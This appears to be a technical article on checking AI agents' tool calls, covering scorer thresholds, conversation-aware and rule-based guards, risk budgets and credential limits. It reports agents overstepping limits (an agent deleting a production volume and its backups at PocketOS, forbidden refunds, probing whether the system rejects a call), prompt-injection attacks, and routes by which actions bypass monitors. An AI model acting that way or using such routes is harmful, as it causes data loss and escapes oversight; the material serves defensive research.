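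One remedy is to ask users for approval less often, and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This may be because they read plans more carefully, but plans may also give them more to disagree with. Each call still needs to be checked after a plan is approved, because the agent can fill in a wrong value when it carries out the plan.

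The other remedy is to let a scorer decide which calls need human review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs and describes this as the only one claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but adds that no product used it. Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans.

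### Choosing thresholds from costs

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The prompt for CARE's judge describes misses as far more harmful than false alarms but gives no ratio. In CARE's tests, lowering the static version's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 catches another 21% of dangerous commands and flags another 21% of safe ones. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each extra catch comes with about 1,000 extra false alarms, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a ratio of about 100 is enough.

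CARE offers three settings that differ only in their thresholds:

| Setting | Allow below | Deny from |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Default | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Wider use of the judge | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An operator with a calibrated score can calculate both thresholds. Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, L the loss if a harmful call runs, c the cost of a review, q the share of harmful calls that reviewers reject, and B the cost of blocking a harmless call. Assume also that reviewers approve every harmless call. The average costs are:

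```
Allow   p × L
Hold    c + p × (1 − q) × L
Block   (1 − p) × B
```

Holding a call is cheaper than allowing it when p is above c / (q × L). Blocking is cheaper than holding when p is above (B − c) / (B + (1 − q) × L). For example, suppose that a review takes one minute, a harmful deletion takes 10 hours to repair, and a wrongly blocked call costs the user 30 minutes of manual work. The best thresholds then depend heavily on the reviewers:

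| Reviewers reject | Allow below | Hold between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of harmful calls | 0.2% | 0.2% and 32% | 32% |
| 13.6% of harmful calls | 1.2% | 1.2% and 5.3% | 5.3% |

When reviewers are inattentive, the scorer should hold fewer calls for review. It should allow more of the low-risk calls, because a review would rarely catch the harm, and block more of the risky ones, because the reviewer would probably approve them.

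The burden of a wrong block also depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks a call, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it try another way. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a retry is less of a burden than a review, so that B is below c, then under the formulas, holding a call is never the best choice. Letting the agent retry works when it has another way to finish the task. If the user does want to delete the old orders, the agent has no safer alternative, so a scorer that blocks the deletion still needs a way for the user to approve it.

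## Harms that argument values do not show

If a harmless call and a disastrous one have identical argument values, a scorer that reads only those values gives them the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The fact that distinguishes them may be in the provider's records, the conversation with the user or the log of earlier calls. Some actions also take effect without a tool call that the scorer could read.

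### What an identifier refers to

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a production storage volume at PocketOS, along with the volume's backups, in a single API call (a request from one program to another). A storage volume is a virtual disk, and a production volume holds the data of a live service. Software usually refers to a volume by an identifier, and nothing in the identifier shows whether the volume is in production. An invented call of this kind could look like this:

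```json
{"name": "delete_volume",
 "arguments": {"volume_id": "vol-7c41e09b"}}
```

A scorer could hold every deletion call for review, since the tool's name identifies them. But an agent that tests software may create and delete temporary volumes all day, and the reviewer would see a series of prompts that differ only in the last eight characters. A language-model judge would do no better than a pattern-matching rule, because nothing in the identifier indicates whether the deletion is harmful.

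The remedy is to look the identifier up before scoring the call, just as a scorer can count the rows that an SQL statement would delete. The lookup might return this:

```
Environment     production
Used by         orders database
Last written    12 seconds ago
Backups         4, deleted with the volume
```

The line about backups matters as much as the one about the environment. If the backups survive the deletion, staff can restore most of the data in a few hours, and if they don't, the loss may be permanent.

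A lookup's reliability depends on the records it reads. A developer may create a volume labelled "test" and later use it for a live service without changing the label. The time of the last write is more reliable because the system records it automatically. If the scorer finds no record of the volume, it should hold the call, since the volume may be important.

Identifiers can hide a disclosure. A call that shares file 5518 with group 92 may send a lunch menu to three colleagues or a list of patients to 3,000 people. An expert could infer a diagnosis from some hospitals' names, but couldn't tell from these numbers what is being shared or with whom, so a better detector of personal data wouldn't help.

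### Permission that depends on the conversation

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that handle customer service for a simulated shop. In each attack, a customer played by GPT-5.6 Sol tries to talk the agent into something the shop's policy forbids, such as sending a refund as store credit to a new e-mail address. If the agent refuses, the customer tries another story. The main test runs 153 attacks, made up of 17 scenarios in nine versions each, against six models.

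One of the defences, Tool-Guard, checks each call that would change something against rules the team derived by hand from the shop's policy. It reads the argument values, the shop's database and the results of the agent's earlier lookups, so it has more information than a scorer that reads only the arguments. For example, when a customer claimed loyalty points for somebody else's receipt, Tool-Guard blocked the call because the payment card and phone number on the receipt didn't match the customer's.

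Tool-Guard doesn't read the conversation, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues identify two attacks that it can't detect for this reason:

- **Password reset.** The agent sends a reset link to an address that the shop has verified, so every field conforms to the policy. But the customer has told the agent that she can no longer open that inbox. In that case, the policy requires a manual identity check.
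- **Refund without return.** The shop has already approved a refund that lets a customer keep the item, and the call matches the approval in every field. Only the conversation shows whether the customer is asking for that approved outcome or pressing for a way to keep the item.

A second defence, Policy-Guard, gives a language model the whole conversation along with the policy and the proposed call. The table shows averages for the six models:

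| | No defence | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that led to a forbidden call or an unauthorised change | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Attacks that led to any failure | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |

The second row understates how well both defences stop harmful calls. At the end of an attack, the customer gives up and accepts something that the policy allows, such as a refund to an existing gift card. If the agent doesn't provide it, that counts as a failure by the agent. Almost three-quarters of the failures under Tool-Guard were of this kind, and a check that can only block calls cannot prevent them. If only forbidden calls and unauthorised changes are counted, Tool-Guard halved the harm.

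Reading the conversation prevented a little more harm, but in 8.1% of legitimate conversations Policy-Guard blocked an authorised call and never let it through. In one of these, the shop had approved a refund and recorded the approval in the customer's profile. Policy-Guard found the record but blocked the refund three times because it required separate evidence that somebody had reviewed the claim.

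An operator could limit this damage by using fixed rules for most calls and having a model read the conversation only for tools such as password resets, where permission depends on what the customer has said. The model would also need instructions on what counts as evidence. For example, a record in the customer's profile is good evidence of approval, but the customer's claim that a supervisor approved the refund is not.

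### The state of the records and the order of calls

LeanGuard, described earlier for its feedback on blocked calls, checks each call against current records and a log of what has happened so far. Sankar and colleagues divide the violations it catches into five kinds:

| Violation | Example | What the check needs besides the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | A required field is missing | The tool's schema |
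| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has departed | Current records |
| Wrong order | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | A log of earlier calls |
| No authority | Changing an order that belongs to another customer | The user's identity and confirmations |
| Prohibited action | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | The policy and the ticket's terms |

In tests on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. About a third were invalid calls, which a schema can catch. Nearly all of those came from phone company agents trying to use tools on the customer's phone, so the share could be different elsewhere. Agents lacked authority for 572 of the stopped calls, including 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, and made 411 in the wrong order. Some calls belong to more than one group, and agents often repeated a call after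 a refusal, so these figures don't count separate mistakes.

LeanGuard's decision rule has four parts:

allow = (at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error)

Under the last condition, missing data leads to a refusal. Without it, a rule such as "the order has not shipped" might pass because the shipping record was unavailable.

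A rule can require that an event happened earlier, that a condition held at the previous relevant event, or that it has held continuously since a certain event. Each rule can also be limited to one customer or one resource, so the agent can't change order B just because it has read order A.

The log also helps with repeated calls. Suppose an agent sends a refund, the connection fails before the response arrives, and the agent sends the same refund again. Both calls have the same arguments, so a scorer that reads only the arguments would give them the same score. LeanGuard records each call before running it. If the rules allow the operation only once, it refuses the second attempt even when the outcome of the first is unknown.

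The frequency of such violations is uncertain. A language-model judge, which was also one of the five models tested, flagged at least one apparent policy violation in 9.7% of the conversations run without LeanGuard. It did the same in 6.5% of the conversations in which LeanGuard explained its refusals and had approved every executed call. Sankar and colleagues examined this second group of flagged conversations and found real requirements that their rules didn't cover, but also errors by the judge, such as flagging 18 roaming activations for phones that were in fact abroad.

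Replaying the unguarded conversations against LeanGuard's own rules gives a firmer but narrower figure. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of about 1,390 conversations (2%). All five models were small (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), and the judge flagged the two smallest about twice as often as the others. A leading model might break such rules less often.

This kind of check takes more preparation than a list of patterns. The team drafted 45 rules for 43 tools with a language model and corrected them by hand. LeanGuard has a mathematical proof that it applies its rules correctly, but the proof can't show whether a rule is missing or wrong. Two of the rules were stricter than the policies they were meant to express, and 164 of the stopped calls broke only those two.

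### Harm spread over several calls

An agent that e-mails one customer's details to an outside address may be doing its job, but one that does this for 40 customers in a row is probably leaking a database. A scorer that rates each message separately will rate the fortieth no riskier than the first. TAS scores single calls, as the previous section showed, but it also gives each task a risk budget that all its steps share.

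TAS runs a step only if the estimated cost of its worst plausible outcomes fits within the remaining budget, and it then subtracts the actual cost. Suppose that the budget is 20, and that each message has a high-end estimate of 9 and an actual cost of 6:

| Message | Budget left | Estimate | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | Run | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | Run | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | Reject | – |

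After a rejection, TAS returns to the state before the step, rules out the rejected action and has the agent choose another. If several attempts fail, for example three, TAS gives a fixed safe answer and ends the task. If the estimate equals the remaining budget, the step runs and the task then ends.

Pan and colleagues found that a budget of about 20 gave a good balance in their tests. A larger budget let the agent finish more tasks but also let more attacks through. But any fixed budget penalises long tasks. If each harmless step used 0.5 of the budget, an agent sorting a large mailbox could use up a budget of 20 in 40 steps without doing anything wrong.

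A running total, like ToolMinimize's privacy cost, also does not account for a name and a diagnosis revealing more together than separately. Each task has its own budget, so an attacker who can spread the leak over several tasks gets a new budget each time.

On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, TAS reduced the average success rate of direct prompt injection across four models from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of indirect injection from 48.6% to 29.7%. These are relative reductions of 41% and 39%, but the paper's text gives 47.95% and 70.25%, which don't match the averages in its table. Task completion without an attack rose from 61.8% to 63.6%.

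It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from sharing the budget. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, direct attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average, more often than with no defence. Without a budget, TAS probably had no limit that could make it reject a step. A fairer test would compare a shared budget with the same fixed limit for every step. The benchmark also measures whether planted instructions succeed, not how much harm builds up over many calls.

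The total takes almost no computation, since TAS only adds one number per step. Most of the system's overhead comes from the sampling behind each estimate. A simpler scorer could therefore keep a total too, and it could count something more specific than risk, such as the number of different people whose details have left the organisation.

### Actions that never reach the scorer

A scorer can only rate the calls that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect. Besides ordinary tool calls, these include a tool's own code writing a file or opening a network connection, a program that keeps running after the call that started it has returned, and a job that the agent schedules for later. In each case, a scorer might rate the initial call but not the operations it leads to.

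The team then measured which actions real checks cover. They replayed a fixed series of 15 actions without a language model, so that every run was the same, while a sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened. Together, a check inside the agent program and another at a gateway in front of its tool servers covered all seven actions that were tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network, ran without a check.

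ActPlane, the only kernel-level control in the team's survey, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Combined with a check on tool calls, it would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, missing only a network message of a type it doesn't monitor. Adding more checks outside the kernel wouldn't cover all 15, because five of the routes bypass every such check.

A kernel check can detect that a program is opening a certain file, but not which tool or conversation led to it, and it also records programs that have nothing to do with the agent. ActPlane depends on the kernel version. It failed to load on two of the versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so they ran it on a third.

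The team chose the actions to exercise different routes, so the eight unchecked actions don't mean that agents evade checks about half the time. The series covered only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the others come from analysing the designs. The measurement also counts an action as checked even if the check reached the wrong decision.

Some routes are easier to block than to monitor. When the team blocked all direct network connections, the two actions that attempted one failed, and the kernel sensor confirmed this. The agent could then reach the network only through the gateway, where a scorer can read its calls.

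The agent's reply to the user can also cause harm, and no check on tool calls can prevent this. With LeanGuard in place, attacks aimed at the text of the reply still succeeded in 30% of the customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41% without it. Some attacks on medical agents, such as those that make an agent ignore a patient's allergies, can succeed through the reply alone. Catching these attacks requires a separate check on what the agent writes.

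### The case for checking arguments anyway

Defenders of argument checks can argue for keeping them and adding other controls to cover these gaps, because the checks take little compute and catch common mistakes. The results for Tool-Guard support this argument. Its rules run without a language model, whereas Policy-Guard made about 0.9 extra model calls per conversation. Tool-Guard also raised the share of legitimate requests that agents completed from 92.7% to 95.6%.

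The improvement on legitimate requests came mostly from preventing the agents' own mistakes. Without a defence, the three open-weight models tested made a forbidden call in 4–7% of legitimate conversations, such as issuing store credit when the customer was entitled to an ordinary refund. With Tool-Guard, no forbidden call went through. When a call was blocked, the agent received a note about the unmet rule and a suggested next step, and 92% of these conversations still ended correctly.

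Fixed rules are also easier to audit. After a wrong decision, an operator can find the rule responsible, correct it and rerun old calls to see what else would change. Customers also can't change a fixed rule's decision by persisting, and Tool-Guard's rules produce the same decision however friendly the conversation has been. Undefended agents failed more often in a harder version of TACT-Bench, where the customer completes an unrelated, legitimate request before starting the attack. Their average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%, apparently because they had become more trusting.

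Tool-Guard never permanently blocked an authorised call in the test, but this result is less impressive than it looks. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had already checked its rules against the correct calls for the benchmark's tasks and confirmed that none would be blocked. A shop with thousands of unforeseen situations can't check its rules this way. The rules also cover only one shop with 33 tools, and somebody has to revise them whenever the policy or a tool changes.

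### Controls that need not recognise the harm

Several other controls limit what a call can do, whatever its arguments appear to mean. The first is a narrow credential. If the agent's cloud provider key has no permission to delete volumes, the provider refuses the deletion whether the agent sends it through a tool, a script or a scheduled job. Read-only database accounts work the same way.

Sankar and colleagues tested such limits on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, by letting agents read public data and the customer's own records but change nothing. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many tasks required a change. At the phone company, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while task completion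 stayed at about 75%. LeanGuard enforced these limits itself, but a credential with the same permissions should have much the same effect on changes to data.

A narrow credential works best when the operator knows what the agent's job requires. An agent that deploys software may need to create volumes and restart services, but it rarely needs to delete a production volume. The operator can reserve that permission for a separate staff account and store the account's key where the agent can't access it.

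The tool can also require confirmation itself. In TACT-Bench, the tool that sends password-reset links checks only that the customer exists and then uses whatever address it receives, which leaves the agent to verify the address. But the agent may leave such checks to the tool. In one conversation, a customer asked for a store credit that nobody had approved, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned that it should try to issue the credit and see whether the system rejected it. Trying this would have been safe if the tool had checked for an approval before issuing the credit.

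For actions that need a person's consent, the tool or a guard in front of it can tie each confirmation to one exact call. LeanGuard ties it to the action, its arguments, the resource and the current state of the records, and accepts it only once. If a user approves the deletion of one volume, the agent can't use that approval for another. The confirmation prompt should show what the identifier refers to, because neither a person nor a scorer can tell from `vol-7c41e09b` that a volume holds production data. Prompts should be rare, because people who see many tend to approve them.

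Recoverable deletion is designed on the assumption that some harmful calls will get through. When the agent deletes a volume, the provider hides it and keeps the data for a few days, during which staff can restore it. This protects the data only if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to shorten the waiting period or erase the hidden copy. The provider has to store the data for longer, and a customer legally required to erase personal data needs a way to do so on time.

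This also changes how strict a scorer needs to be. In the previous section's example, a review took one minute, reviewers rejected 90% of harmful calls, and a harmful deletion took 10 hours to repair. Holding a call was then worthwhile once the probability of harm passed 0.2%. If staff can undo the deletion in 10 minutes, the threshold becomes

1 / (0.9 × 10) ≈ 11%

so the scorer can let many more uncertain deletions run without review.

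Separate backups protect against the loss of both the volume and its hidden copy. The credential that can delete the volume must not be able to delete the backups, so they could be kept in another account, for instance. Otherwise, the same call may remove the volume and its backups, as happened at PocketOS. Staff also have to test that they can restore the data. Even a good backup lacks any changes made after it ran, so restoring from a nightly backup can lose a full day's orders.

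Recoverable deletion and backups cannot undo a disclosure, such as an e-mail with Maria's address that reaches the wrong inbox. A credential that allows mail only to the clinic's own domain would prevent some of these errors, but an agent that writes to patients has to send mail outside that domain. Such an agent still needs a check of the recipient and message body before sending, even though the check will miss some of the harm.
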